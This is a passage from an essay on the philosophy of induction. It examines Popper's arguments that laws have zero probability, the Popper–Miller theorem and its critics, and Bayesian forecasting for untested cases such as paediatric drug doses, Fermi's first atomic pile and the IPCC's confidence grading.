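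5. As n grows without limit, pⁿ tends to zero, so P(law) = 0.
6. By Bayes's theorem, P(law|E) is then zero as well for any evidence E that had a probability above zero.

A high p doesn't change this. If p is 0.99, the probability that 100 instances are all true is about 0.37, and for 1,000 instances it is about 0.00004. Popper says p can't be exactly 1 either, because "all swans are black" would then be as certain as "all swans are white". Both can be true only if there are no swans, so it would follow from logic alone that there are none.

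A law can have a probability of zero and still be true. Popper points out that the probability of randomly drawing a prime number from an urn of balls numbered from 1 to n tends to zero as n grows, although there are infinitely many primes. But *Popper's falsification and corroboration from the statistical perspectives* (2020) notes that a law with a prior probability of zero can never gain probability from evidence.

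The argument's weak point is the assumption in line 3 that the instances are independent. If they are, then after a million white swans the next swan is no more likely to be white than the first one was. The assumption therefore rules out learning from experience before the argument draws any conclusion about laws. A critic who thinks people can learn which probabilities to assign will reject the assumption.

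Popper anticipated this objection. He answered that people learn by testing theories and corroborating them, even if the probabilities of those theories stay at zero. He also thought that independence was the only reasonable assumption for someone with no information. To assume otherwise, he said, is to assume something like a causal connection between one instance and the next, which is a claim about the world that logic alone cannot establish.

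The urn from the coin-toss example shows that one observation can change the probability of another without a causal connection between them. The urn contained either only white balls or equal numbers of white and black ones, so the first draw had a 0.75 probability of being white. After a white ball is drawn and put back, the probability that the second will be white rises to 0.83. The first draw does not affect the second, but it gives information about the urn's uncertain contents. Popper is right that logic does not require us to think of swans this way, but neither does it require us to treat them as independent.

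Popper has a version of the argument that does not assume independence. Suppose that, among n swans, every number of white ones from 0 to n is equally probable. The probability that all n are white is then 1/(n + 1), which also tends to zero as n grows. On this assumption, people do learn from observation. After 1,000 white swans, the next is white with a probability of about 0.999, and the next 1,000 are all white with a probability of about 0.5. But the probability that every swan in an infinite universe is white remains zero.

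Popper also argues from the number of possible laws. If infinitely many rival laws were equally probable, each would have probability zero, since their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1. Bayesians can avoid this with unequal priors, such as 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Wrinch and Jeffreys proposed ranking laws this way by simplicity, with circles ahead of ellipses. Popper objected that the circle theory entails the ellipse theory and so cannot be more probable. Wrinch and Jeffreys can answer this by comparing circles only with elongated ellipses, since neither theory then entails the other. Popper would still call the elongated ellipses more probable because there are many more of them, but that assumes every curve is equally probable, which Jeffreys denied.

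The result also creates a problem for Popper, who had suggested measuring a theory's content as 1 − P(theory). If every law has a probability of zero, this measure gives all laws, and even contradictions, the same content. He therefore had to add a finer ranking, based on how improbable each law would be in a large but finite universe.

### Carnap and Hintikka

Carnap, who spent many years developing a logic of induction, accepted that laws have zero probability in an infinite universe. He did not accept independence. In the simplest case, with only two kinds of thing, his rule for the next swan after w white ones out of n is

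P(next is white) = (w + λ/2) / (n + λ)

The number λ sets how slowly experience changes expectations. With λ = 2, after ten white swans in a row, the probability that the next swan is white is 11/12, or about 0.92. If λ is infinite, the probability stays at 1/2 however many white swans are seen, which is equivalent to Popper's assumption that the observations are independent with p = 1/2. Carnap required λ to be finite because otherwise nobody could learn from experience.

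Carnap did not think it a great loss that laws have zero probability, since laws are "not indispensable for making predictions". He held that a scientist can predict the next swan's colour directly from the swans already observed. Popper objected that this makes theories redundant, and that an account of science in which nobody needs theories must be wrong.

Carnap's answer is good enough for someone who wants to know about the next swan, or the next thousand. Popper's objection is stronger when a theory predicts something of a new kind. In 1919 there was no record of starlight bending by 1.75 seconds of arc from which to estimate the next case. The prediction came from Einstein's equations, and a rule for counting past instances could not have produced it.

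The Finnish philosopher Jaakko Hintikka showed in the 1960s that an inductive logic can give laws positive probabilities even in an infinite universe. He began by asking which kinds of thing exist, rather than what the next thing will be like. In a simplified version with two kinds, either all swans are white, or none are, or there are some of each. Suppose that each possibility has a prior of 1/3, and that if there are some of each, all proportions of white swans are equally probable. The probability of seeing n white swans in a row is then 1 if all are white, 0 if none are, and 1/(n + 1) if there are some of each. By Bayes's theorem,

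P(all swans are white | n white swans) = (1/3) / [1/3 + 1/3 × 1/(n + 1)] = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

After ten white swans, the law has a probability of about 0.92, the same as Carnap's rule gave for the next swan alone. *Non-zero probabilities for universal generalizations* (Holm 2013) starts from Carnap's approach and gives universal laws positive probabilities by adding a rule that corrects the inductive method as evidence comes in.

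If a law has a prior probability above zero, the probability of each new instance, given the earlier ones, must tend to 1 as instances accumulate. This is because the law cannot be more probable than the conjunction of its first n instances, whose probability is the product of these conditional probabilities, so the product can never fall below the law's prior. For example, if a person gives "all swans are white" a prior of only 0.001 and then sees only white swans, she can give the next swan a probability of 0.9 or less of being white at most 65 times, because 0.9^66 is less than 0.001.

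Popper tried to show that this leads to absurdity. For any series of coin tosses, someone can construct a law that fits them all and predicts heads next, and another that fits them all and predicts tails. It would be absurd if both predictions had probabilities close to 1. But the result applies to a law whose prior stays the same as the evidence grows. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible series of 1,000 tosses, so most laws built to fit one of them must have tiny priors. For those laws, 1,000 tosses are too few for the result to imply anything about the next toss.

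Logic doesn't settle whether every law should have a prior probability of zero, because either answer rests on an assumption about induction that Hume would have wanted justified. A zero prior assumes that experience can never make a law probable, while a positive prior assumes that a long enough run of successes is a reason to expect more.

### The Popper–Miller theorem

The third argument, from Popper and Miller's *A proof of the impossibility of inductive probability* (1983), grants that evidence can make a theory more probable but denies that this is induction. Popper and Miller remark that such proofs have been falling "dead-born from the Press" since Hume's *Treatise*.

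Popper and Miller define the support that evidence e gives to a hypothesis h as the change in its probability, P(h|e) − P(h). They then split h into two statements, "h or e" and "h or not e", which together are equivalent to h. The first follows deductively from e. The second is the weakest statement that, combined with the first, implies h, and they take it to be everything in h that goes beyond e.

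Suppose someone draws one of ten tickets numbered 1 to 10. Let h be "the number is 1 or 2" and e "the number is 4 or lower". Then P(h) is 0.2 and P(e) is 0.4. Since h entails e, P(h|e) is 0.2/0.4, or 0.5.

| Statement | Meaning here | Before e | After e | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h | 1 or 2 | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.3 |
| h or e | 4 or lower | 0.4 | 1 | +0.6 |
| h or not e | neither 3 nor 4 | 0.8 | 0.5 | −0.3 |

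The support for "h or e" and the support for "h or not e" always add up to the support for h. This follows from the rule that, for any two statements, P(A) + P(B) = P(A and B) + P(A or B). If A is "h or e" and B is "h or not e", then "A and B" is equivalent to h, and "A or B" is certain. Their probabilities therefore add up to P(h) + 1 before the evidence and P(h|e) + 1 after it. The difference between these sums is P(h|e) − P(h), which is the support for h.

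The support for "h or not e" is never positive. Once e is known, "not e" is false, so P(h or not e|e) = P(h|e). Beforehand, "h or not e" fails only if e is true and h is false, so

P(h or not e) = 1 − P(e) × (1 − P(h|e))

Subtracting this from P(h|e) gives

support for "h or not e" = −(1 − P(h|e)) × (1 − P(e))

Neither factor can be negative, so the support is at most zero, and it is negative unless e was already certain or makes h certain. In the example it is −0.5 × 0.6 = −0.3, because the evidence has eliminated tickets 5 to 10, all of which made "neither 3 nor 4" true.

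Popper and Miller conclude that evidence supports only the part of a hypothesis that can be deduced from the evidence, and that it counts against the rest. They call this result "completely devastating to the inductive interpretation of the calculus of probability".

### What goes beyond the evidence

Most critics accept the arithmetic but deny that "h or not e" is the part of h that goes beyond e. Let h be "all swans are white" and e be "all the swans observed so far are white". The statement "the next swan will be white" follows from h and goes beyond e. But it does not follow from "h or not e" unless e is added, because "h or not e" would also be true if one of the earlier swans had been black. So "h or not e" leaves out the prediction people care about, even though it was supposed to contain everything in h that goes beyond the evidence. Intellectual Mathematics' *The Popper-Miller argument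 against probabilistic induction* quotes a 1994 verdict that philosophers had "almost uniformly rejected" the proposal, mainly because of examples like this.

Popper and Miller replied in 1987. Intellectual Mathematics reports that they accepted their critics' facts but called the objection "devoid of merit" because it did not show that evidence can support a statement with which it shares no content. They also challenged their critics to find a better definition of the part that goes beyond e, and at least two philosophers later tried.

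Popper and Miller's claim about shared content is true, but two statements can share content in their sense very easily. "The first ball is white" and "the second ball is white" do so because both entail "at least one of the two balls is white". Almost any observation shares content with almost any prediction in this way. In the urn filled after a coin toss, drawing a white ball first raises the probability that the second is white from 0.75 to 0.83. Even if Popper and Miller call that support deductive, someone who bets on the second ball is still using one draw to predict another.

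The philosopher Isaac Levi pointed out in 1984 that h can be split differently, as *The Popper-Miller theorem is the Bayesian transitivity paradox* (2022) notes. In the ten-ticket example, h can be split into "the number is 8 or lower", which follows from e, and "the number is 1, 2, 9 or 10". The evidence raises the probability of the first from 0.8 to 1 and that of the second from 0.4 to 0.5. The gains of 0.2 and 0.1 still add up to 0.3, but now both are positive. Popper and Miller would object that the second part repeats some of the content of e, since both rule out the numbers from 5 to 8. They want the remainder of h to repeat nothing in e, and only "h or not e" meets that condition.

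*The Popper-Miller theorem is the Bayesian transitivity paradox* shows with a little algebra that this condition guarantees the result. If the support for h is the sum of the support for a deduced part and the support for a remainder, and the deduced part always gains at least as much support as h does, then the remainder can never gain any. This holds for any measure of support, whether or not it uses probabilities. So the negative result comes from how Popper and Miller divide the hypothesis, and gives no special reason to distrust probability.

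### Whether the support is deductive

Donald Gillies, who defended the theorem in 1986, argued that since "h or e" follows from e, the support e gives it must be purely deductive. Eells (1988), in *On the Alleged Impossibility of Inductive Probability*, replied that this support depends on the probability of "h or e" both before and after e is learned, and deduction explains only why it is 1 afterward.

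He gives two cases with the same logical relations between hypothesis and evidence. In both, the evidence lowers the probability of "h or not e" by 0.2. The probability of "h or e" rises from 0.7 to 1 in the first case, so the probability of h rises by 0.1, but it rises from 0.9 to 1 in the second, so the probability of h falls by 0.1. So deductive relations alone cannot determine whether the evidence raises or lowers the probability of h.

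Whether one draw from an urn is evidence about the next depends on what people believe about the urn. If they know that exactly half the balls are white, a first white ball leaves the probability of a second at 0.5. If they think the urn might contain only white balls, the first draw is evidence about the second. The statements about the two draws, and everything that follows from them, are the same in both cases.

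Intellectual Mathematics attacks another assumption in the 1987 paper. Given that e is true, h and "h or not e" are equivalent, so Popper and Miller assume that e gives both the same inductive support. Suppose that e is again "the number is 4 or lower", but h is now "the number is 5". The evidence refutes h, whose probability falls from 0.1 to zero. The probability of "h or not e", now "the number is 5 or higher", falls from 0.6 to zero. If both falls contain the same inductive part, −0.6, then h must have received deductive support of +0.5 from the evidence that refuted it. Townsend (1989), in *Partly Deductive Support in The Popper-Miller Argument*, had also criticised the idea of a deductive part of support, and Intellectual Mathematics credits him with the point that on such a view even a contradiction receives deductive support.

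### An answer without priors

Some statisticians still take the theorem seriously. *Induction and the rule of succession through a possibilistic inferential model lens* (2026) cites it as one reason to doubt that Bayesian probability solves the problem of induction, and proposes a method that uses no priors. The method starts by giving every hypothesis that is not trivially true or false a lower probability of 0 and an upper probability of 1. The data can then raise the lower probability or reduce the upper one.

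Suppose someone draws ten balls from an urn, replacing each one, and all ten are white. Call this evidence e, and let h be "more than 70 per cent of the balls are white". For each proportion that h excludes, the method calculates how often an urn with that proportion would produce a result that fits it as badly as ten white balls do. The highest figure, for an urn with exactly 70 per cent white balls, is about 0.03, so the lower probability of h is 1 minus this, or about 0.97. Once e is known, the method treats "h or not e" in the same way as h and gives it the same lower probability. The paper concludes that evidence can support "h or not e" after all.

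This conclusion is doubtful, because "h or not e" did not really start at zero. If 70 per cent of the balls or fewer are white, ten white draws in a row happen at most 2.8 per cent of the time. So whatever the urn contained, "h or not e" had a probability of at least 0.972 before the first draw. Afterwards the method gives it a lower probability of 0.970, which is slightly less. The method cannot raise the probability here, because the amount it subtracts from 1 includes the probability of the observed result itself.

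The method gives h a high lower probability without a prior, which is useful to someone who has no basis for choosing one. But it relies on the assumptions that the draws are independent and the urn's contents stay the same, so anyone who uses it to predict the eleventh ball needs some other reason to believe that the contents haven't changed.

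## Predictions about systems a theory has not been tested on

People often have to use a theory on a kind of system it has not been tested on, unlike someone who draws an eleventh ball from the same urn as the first ten. In the 1950s, for example, doctors gave newborns the antibiotic chloramphenicol in doses scaled to body weight. Most older patients tolerated the drug, but a newborn's liver cannot yet break it down fast enough, and many babies died before doctors understood why.

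Statistical learning theory offers no guarantee for predictions about an untested system, because its bounds assume that new cases come from the same distribution as the old ones. Popper's rule and Bayes's theorem still apply, but we can conclude less from them about an untested system than about a tested one.

### Popper on new fields of application

Popper gives far more weight to a theory's success in a new field than to another repetition of an old test. He therefore holds that a more universal theory can become better corroborated than a narrow one, because it could fail in more fields.

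In a footnote to an appendix of *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper suggests that scientists could also state corroboration field by field. C_F(x,y) measures how well theory x has stood up to the tests y in a field of application F. The theory's total corroboration is the sum of its scores in independent fields. A theory about doses might score 0.9 for adults and zero for newborns, on whom it has not been tested. Its total would also be 0.9, so a doctor who saw only the total could not tell which patients it came from.

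Popper does not say how to divide the fields, so a doctor who counts all human beings as one field can report the adult results as corroboration for newborns too without violating the formula.

Before anyone has run the new test, Popper can only repeat his advice to prefer the best-tested theory. He calls this preference "risky but rational" without saying how risky it is.

### Two forecasts from the same evidence

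A Bayesian can put a number on the risk. Suppose that doctors have a formula for the dose that should bring the level of some drug in a patient's blood into the safe range. It has worked for all ten adults they have tried it on, and they now want to use it on children. They consider three hypotheses:

- U: The formula works for all adults and all children.
- R: The formula works for all adults, but each child has only a 0.1 probability of ending up in the safe range.
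- N: The formula is useless, and every patient, adult or child, has a 0.5 probability of ending up in the safe range.

Suppose the priors are 0.3 for U, 0.1 for R and 0.6 for N. Ten successes in a row are certain on U and on R, and have a probability of 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.001, on N. By Bayes's theorem,

P(U | ten adults) = 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.5¹⁰) = 0.749

The table also shows what happens if the doctors then treat one child and the formula works.

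| Hypothesis | Prior | After ten adults | Probability of success with a child | After ten adults and one child |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U | 0.3 | 0.749 | 1 | 0.967 |
| R | 0.1 | 0.250 | 0.1 | 0.032 |
| N | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.5 | 0.001 |

The ten adults have almost eliminated N, but the odds between U and R were 3 to 1 at the start and are still 3 to 1. After a thousand adults, U would have risen only to 0.75. (Green and grue are related in the same way, except that doctors need not wait until 2050 to test a child.)

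The same evidence therefore gives the formula a probability of 0.999 of working for the next adult, but only 0.77 for the first child. Anyone who calls the formula "99.9 per cent reliable" without saying that the figure applies to adults is misinforming parents.

One success with a child raises the probability of U to 0.97, which no number of tests on adults could have done. A failure would refute U and raise the probability of R to 0.997. The success raises U's probability this much because R made it improbable. If R had given each child a 0.9 probability of ending in the safe range, the same success would have raised U's probability only from 0.75 to 0.77.

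Popper's own measure of explanatory power ranks the tests in the same order. He has a version that takes account of background knowledge z:

E(x,y,z) = [P(y|x and z) − P(y|z)] / [P(y|x and z) + P(y|z)]

Let x be U, and let z be the ten adult results. If y is success with an eleventh adult, P(y|z) is 0.999 and E is about 0.0004. If y is success with a first child, P(y|z) is 0.77 and E is about 0.13, roughly 350 times as large.

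However, Popper cannot easily accept the probabilities behind this result. When he argued that every law has a probability of zero, he assumed that its instances are independent. On that assumption, the eleventh adult's result is as surprising as the first one's, so repeating a test never becomes less valuable. He could reply that after a few tests doctors accept, as a conjecture, that the formula works for adults and add this to their background knowledge, so another adult success surprises nobody. But they could equally have accepted the conjecture that it works for everyone, and then a success with a child would not surprise them either. To call the test on a child severe, they need a reason to accept the conjecture about adults but not the one about everyone.

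### Where the odds come from

Until someone tests a child, the forecast for children depends mainly on the prior odds. If U had started at 0.1 and R at 0.3, the same ten adults would have left U at 0.25 and the forecast for the first child at 0.33. Raising U to 0.97 would then take successes with two children instead of one.

Doctors can base these odds on past cases. If 30 of the last 40 formulas that worked for adults also worked for children, 3 to 1 is a sensible starting point. The history of physics is a more general guide. Newton's mechanics still works for bridges, where it had already succeeded, but it fails for particles moving at nearly the speed of light. This suggests giving R considerable weight whenever a theory is applied outside the conditions in which it has passed its tests. Both arguments are inductive, so a strict follower of Popper could not use either.

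Knowledge of what the two systems share can also change the odds. Suppose a pharmacologist finds that children over five break the drug down with the same enzyme as adults, and at the same rate per kilogram. If this finding is four times as probable on U as on R, the odds for these children rise from 3:1 to 12:1, and the probability of U rises to about 0.92 before any child has taken the drug. Norton, who thinks that every good induction depends on facts about its subject, would say that the fact about the enzyme justifies the inference. But the shared fact has to be relevant, and the doctors who scaled chloramphenicol by weight relied on a similarity between babies and adults that was not.

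The calculation can also go wrong because the true hypothesis is not on the list. Gelman and Shalizi describe a model of American elections in which richer people were more likely to vote Republican, by the same amount in every state. Graphs of survey data showed that income made much more difference to how people voted in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. The researchers therefore let the effect of income vary between states. After the 2008 election, they tried to extend this model to separate ethnic groups, and again it did not fit. They had to allow support for a party to rise with income and then fall.

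Comparing the posteriors of the earlier models could not have revealed this fault, because none of those models allowed for such patterns. The researchers found it because they already had survey answers from the new groups. A doctor with no results from children has nothing to check the formula against, so she should treat 0.77 as a rough figure that does not account for anything she has not thought of.

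### The first atomic pile

Sometimes it is too dangerous to find out that a prediction is false by testing it. Salmon gives the example of the first atomic pile, a stack of graphite and uranium that physicists built under the stands of a sports ground at the University of Chicago in 1942. When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, which can split further atoms in a chain reaction. The physicists had to predict whether they could control a self-sustaining chain reaction before anyone had produced one. According to Salmon, if they had been unable to control it, a nuclear holocaust might have engulfed the city and perhaps the whole earth.

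He exaggerates the danger, because the reaction could not have spread to wood and concrete, whose atoms do not split in this way. But a pile out of control could have caught fire and scattered radioactive material over a crowded city. A theorist would have learned a lot from a false prediction, but that would have been an unacceptable way to learn.

A follower of Popper can fairly point out that the physicists took the risk gradually. Enrico Fermi, who led the work, and his colleagues had already built about thirty smaller piles that could not sustain a reaction. As the large pile grew, they counted its neutrons and predicted the layer at which the reaction would sustain itself. On 2 December, Fermi had a colleague pull out the last control rod in stages, and predicted at each stage where the count would level off. If a prediction had failed, they could have pushed the rod back in and looked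 for the mistake. Popper recommended much the same approach to governments, which he wanted to make small reforms and correct them as they went.

These steps reduced the risk but did not eliminate it. Below the threshold for a self-sustaining reaction, the neutron count in a pile rises and then levels off, while above the threshold it keeps rising. Every test below the threshold was compatible with both U, the hypothesis that the rods would also control the reaction above it, and R, the hypothesis that the reaction would grow too fast for the rods to control.

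The physicists had a good reason to favour U. Fewer than one in a hundred neutrons come out seconds after the atom splits, instead of immediately. Other physicists had discovered this delay in 1939 in small samples of uranium, and it does not depend on the size of the pile. Just above the threshold, the reaction cannot grow without these late neutrons, so it grows slowly enough for someone to push a rod back in. Fermi's team still had to assume that uranium in the pile would behave like uranium in a laboratory. Hume's argument applies to that assumption, but the assumption was much safer than assuming that a pile above the threshold behaves like one below it.

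Danny Frederick draws a stricter conclusion from Popper's philosophy in *Falsificationism and the Pragmatic Problem of Induction*. He argues that Popper slipped back into induction when he told people to act on the best-tested theory, since that advice makes sense only if the theory will go on succeeding. He adds that scientists who try to refute a theory act against it without being irrational. His example is Edison, who produced an electric light that, according to Frederick, scientific opinion had unanimously declared impossible. Frederick concludes that reason equally permits acting on the best-tested theory and acting against it.

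Frederick's view that reason does not require anyone to act on a theory's predictions is consistent, but it would have permitted Fermi to pull the control rod all the way out on the first attempt. In answer to a similar worry, Frederick remarks that someone who wants to refute Galileo's law of falling bodies can find other ways than jumping from a tenth-storey window. This is sensible advice, but the only reason to think the other ways are safer is a prediction about what happens to people who jump, and on his view reason does not require anyone to act on that prediction.

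### How the IPCC grades its findings

Climate scientists check their models against a record of temperatures that goes back to about 1850, then use them to project a climate warmer than any in that record. They cannot test the models on that warmer climate beforehand. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses the research for governments. Its 2021 assessment of the physical science is still the latest, because countries failed in October for the sixth time to agree on a timeline for the next set of reports (Carbon Brief, *Q&A*, 2026).

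Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out the grading system that the 2021 assessment also uses. In outline, the authors of a chapter proceed as follows:

1. They judge the evidence for a finding to be limited, medium or robust, according to its type, amount, quality and consistency.
2. They judge the agreement to be low, medium or high.
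3. They combine the two into a level of confidence, from very low to very high. If the evidence is limited and the agreement is low, they report just that and assign no level.
4. If they can justify a number, they add a likelihood. "Likely" means a probability of at least 66 per cent, "very likely" at least 90 and "virtually certain" at least 99. To state the likelihood of an outcome, they should have high or very high confidence in the finding.
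5. They explain their reasons in the chapter, so that readers can trace the judgement back to the evidence.

For example, the 2021 report calls it virtually certain that the upper ocean has warmed since the 1970s, and extremely likely (at least 95 per cent) that human influence is the main cause. The first finding comes from measurements, while the second also requires an estimate of what the ocean would have done without human influence. The report's best estimate is that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by 3°C, with a likely range of 2.5 to 4°C.

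Confidence in a finding is different from the likelihood of an outcome. A person might say that a coin has a 0.5 probability of landing heads because they know it is fair, or because they know nothing about it. Mastrandrea and colleagues forbid IPCC authors to write "about as likely as not" when they mean that they do not know. They also say that confidence "should not be interpreted probabilistically". In that respect confidence resembles Popper's corroboration, which is also a report on the evidence and not a probability. But the IPCC uses confidence to decide whether its reports may state a probability about the future, and Popper never allowed corroboration to be used that way.

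### A Popperian reply to Norton

Norton regards this grading as plainly inductive. He notes that the words "Popper" and "falsifiability" each appear only once in the 2021 report's nearly 2,400 pages. This fits his main complaint that falsificationism does not describe how successful science works. He also applies Salmon's argument to climate policy, arguing that governments have no reason to believe a projection that has merely survived tests.

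A Popperian has a better answer than Norton allows to the question of what governments should do. Carrying on as before is also a policy, and it too depends on a prediction that further emissions will do little harm. Critics can test the theories behind both policies. The theory behind cutting emissions has survived such tests, but its main rivals have not. If a brighter sun had caused the recent warming, the upper stratosphere should have warmed as well, whereas carbon dioxide should cool it, and it has cooled. After Mount Pinatubo erupted in 1991, climate modellers predicted that its haze would cool the planet by about half a degree by late 1992, and the planet cooled by roughly that much.

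The models' success with Pinatubo is a good reply to someone who rejects the physics altogether. It helps less with deciding how much warming to prepare for. The haze from Pinatubo cleared within a few years, so the eruption did not test the models' predictions of slow changes, such as the melting of ice sheets. Someone who thinks the models work only for brief changes close to today's climate would also have expected them to get Pinatubo right.

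A city planning a sea wall needs to know the probability of a flood as well as how the theories rank. If the wall costs £10 million and would prevent a flood that does £1,000 million of damage, it is worth building when the probability of the flood is above 1 in 100. Popper's appraisal does not give a probability, and the IPCC's vocabulary does not always give one precise enough to use, since "unlikely" covers everything from zero to 33 per cent. Mastrandrea and colleagues therefore ask IPCC authors to give a full range of probabilities where they can, including those of improbable outcomes that would do great damage.

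They also warn that experts tend to underestimate structural uncertainty, which arises when people misunderstand how a system works. Suppose that twenty models make the same prediction about a warmer world, but their makers checked them all against the same century and built in the same assumption about clouds. If that assumption fails at higher temperatures, all twenty will be wrong. Adding another such model is like testing the dose on another adult. Ice ages and ancient warm periods are more useful because they let scientists test the models on climates very different from today's. Laboratory measurements of how carbon dioxide absorbs radiation also help, for the same reason that measurements on small samples of uranium helped Fermi.

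Groups of experts can also become overconfident, so the guidance suggests that each author write down an estimate before the group discusses it. Better assessment of uncertainty was still on the agenda at the IPCC's *Workshops on Engaging Diverse Knowledge Systems and on Methods of Assessment* (2026), held in Reading that February.

Norton is therefore right that governments need forecasts graded by how much confidence they deserve, and that Popper's philosophy cannot supply those grades. But the grades for forecasts about a much warmer world depend heavily on how well forecasters understand what that world has in common with ours.

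### Choosing the first test

In the dose example, the doctors should stop testing adults and test the formula on a child under both rules. Popper's reason is that the formula is most likely to fail in the new field. The Bayesian reason is that U and R give very different probabilities for a child's result but the same probability for another adult's.

Popper and a Bayesian may disagree about which child to test first. The most severe test would be on a newborn, the patient least like an adult. A Bayesian can take into account the harm a failure would do, and may begin with a sixteen-year-old, though a success there would be little evidence about newborns. Popper could agree to this out of ordinary decency, but his theory provides no way to weigh severity against harm.

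Researchers can sometimes make a test less harmful while keeping most of its severity. If the formula also predicts the blood level from a hundredth of the normal dose, doctors can give a newborn that amount and measure the level. They must also assume that the body handles small and large doses in the same way, which they can test separately in adults.

Researchers should report the results as Popper suggested, listing the tests by field and leaving untested fields blank. They can then add the Bayesian forecast and the odds behind it: "It worked for ten adults out of ten. Nobody has tested it on children yet. If you think it three times as likely to work for children as to work only for adults, the probability that it will work for the first child is 0.77." Readers who prefer other odds can recalculate the probability.

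### Acting before the test

Let p be the probability that the prediction is right, G the benefit if it is and L the harm if it is wrong. Acting is better than doing nothing if

p × G > (1 − p) × L

With p at 0.77, the doctors should treat the first child only if a failure would do less than about 3.4 times as much harm as a success would do good. At Chicago, a disaster might have been a million times as bad as a success was good. The physicists would then have needed a probability of failure below about one in a million, and prior odds of 3 to 1 could not give them a probability that low.

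Testing first often increases the expected benefit greatly, even when acting at once would do more good than harm on average. Suppose 1,000 children need the drug, and each success has a value of 1 and each failure a value of −3. If the doctors treat all the children at once, the expected benefit is 1,000 × (0.775 − 0.225 × 3), or about 100. If they treat one child first and continue only if the formula works, they have a 0.775 probability of treating the other 999, each with a 0.97 probability of success. The expected benefit is then about 680. The gain comes from stopping after a first failure, so it requires that the other children can wait.

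A probability of 0.77 is easily good enough if a child will die tonight without the drug and nothing else is available, but it may not be if the child has a mild infection that will clear up within a week. Popper would tell the doctor to prefer the best-tested formula in both cases. To see why she should use it on the first child and perhaps not on the second, she needs an estimate of how likely it is to fail.
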